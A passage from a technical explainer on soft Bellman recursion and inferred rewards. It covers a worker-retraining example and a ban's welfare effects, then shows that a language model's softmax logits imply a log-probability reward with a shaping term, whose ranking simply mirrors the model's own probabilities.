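Leaving the decision to the worker is the best of the three options if private shocks caused the variation in the worker's past choices, and ties for best if a taste for randomness did. An assistant that maximises the inferred reward always retrains, which helps the worker only if the variation was due to error.

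The last row also describes a government ban on staying in the old job. The ban lowers the worker's welfare by 0.554 if the random part reflects private reasons or a taste for randomness, and raises it by 0.551 if the random part is error. Whether the ban looks good or bad therefore depends on whether the random part counts as a benefit, not on whether it comes from shocks or tastes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market which found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. Any such estimate requires deciding whether buyers' unobserved reasons count towards their welfare.

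### Rewards read from a language model

The same algebra applies to language models. The 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* reports a finding that any language model trained in the standard way, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. The soft Bellman recursion helps explain in what sense this could be true.

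Let the state be the text so far and the action the next token. A language model computes a number for each possible token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. If we read the logits as soft action values, with σ = 1 and no discounting, V(s) is their log-sum-exp. Inverting the recursion then gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

where s' is the text with the new token added. This is the log-policy reward with a shaping term. Any softmax policy yields a reward in this way, so the existence of one says little about its quality.

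The shaping term makes the scores of single tokens hard to interpret. Adding 10 to every logit for the token after a particular word leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the reward for writing that word by 10 and raises the reward for whatever token comes next by 10. Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine such constants, and a token's score may partly reflect an arbitrary number.

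The intermediate constants cancel when rewards are summed over a complete response. If finished text has a value of zero, the total reward is the log-probability of the response plus V for the prompt. The extracted reward therefore ranks responses to the same prompt exactly as the model's probabilities do, so a popular misconception scores higher than a correct answer if the model assigns it a higher probability. Totals for different prompts are not comparable, because V for each prompt contains its own arbitrary constant.

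These formulas also imply a limit on what further training on the extracted reward can achieve. Maximising the reward together with an entropy term at σ = 1 returns the original model. Without the entropy term, the best policy always gives the original model's most probable response. Training on this reward alone can therefore improve the model only if it already tends to give better responses higher probability, because the training works by making probable responses more probable.

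Changed transitions are less of a problem for a language model than for the worker, because adding a token to a text has the same result everywhere. They matter again when the tokens are commands to a computer or messages to a person. The log-probabilities then reflect how such actions turned out in the training text, and the same actions may turn out differently where the model is now used.
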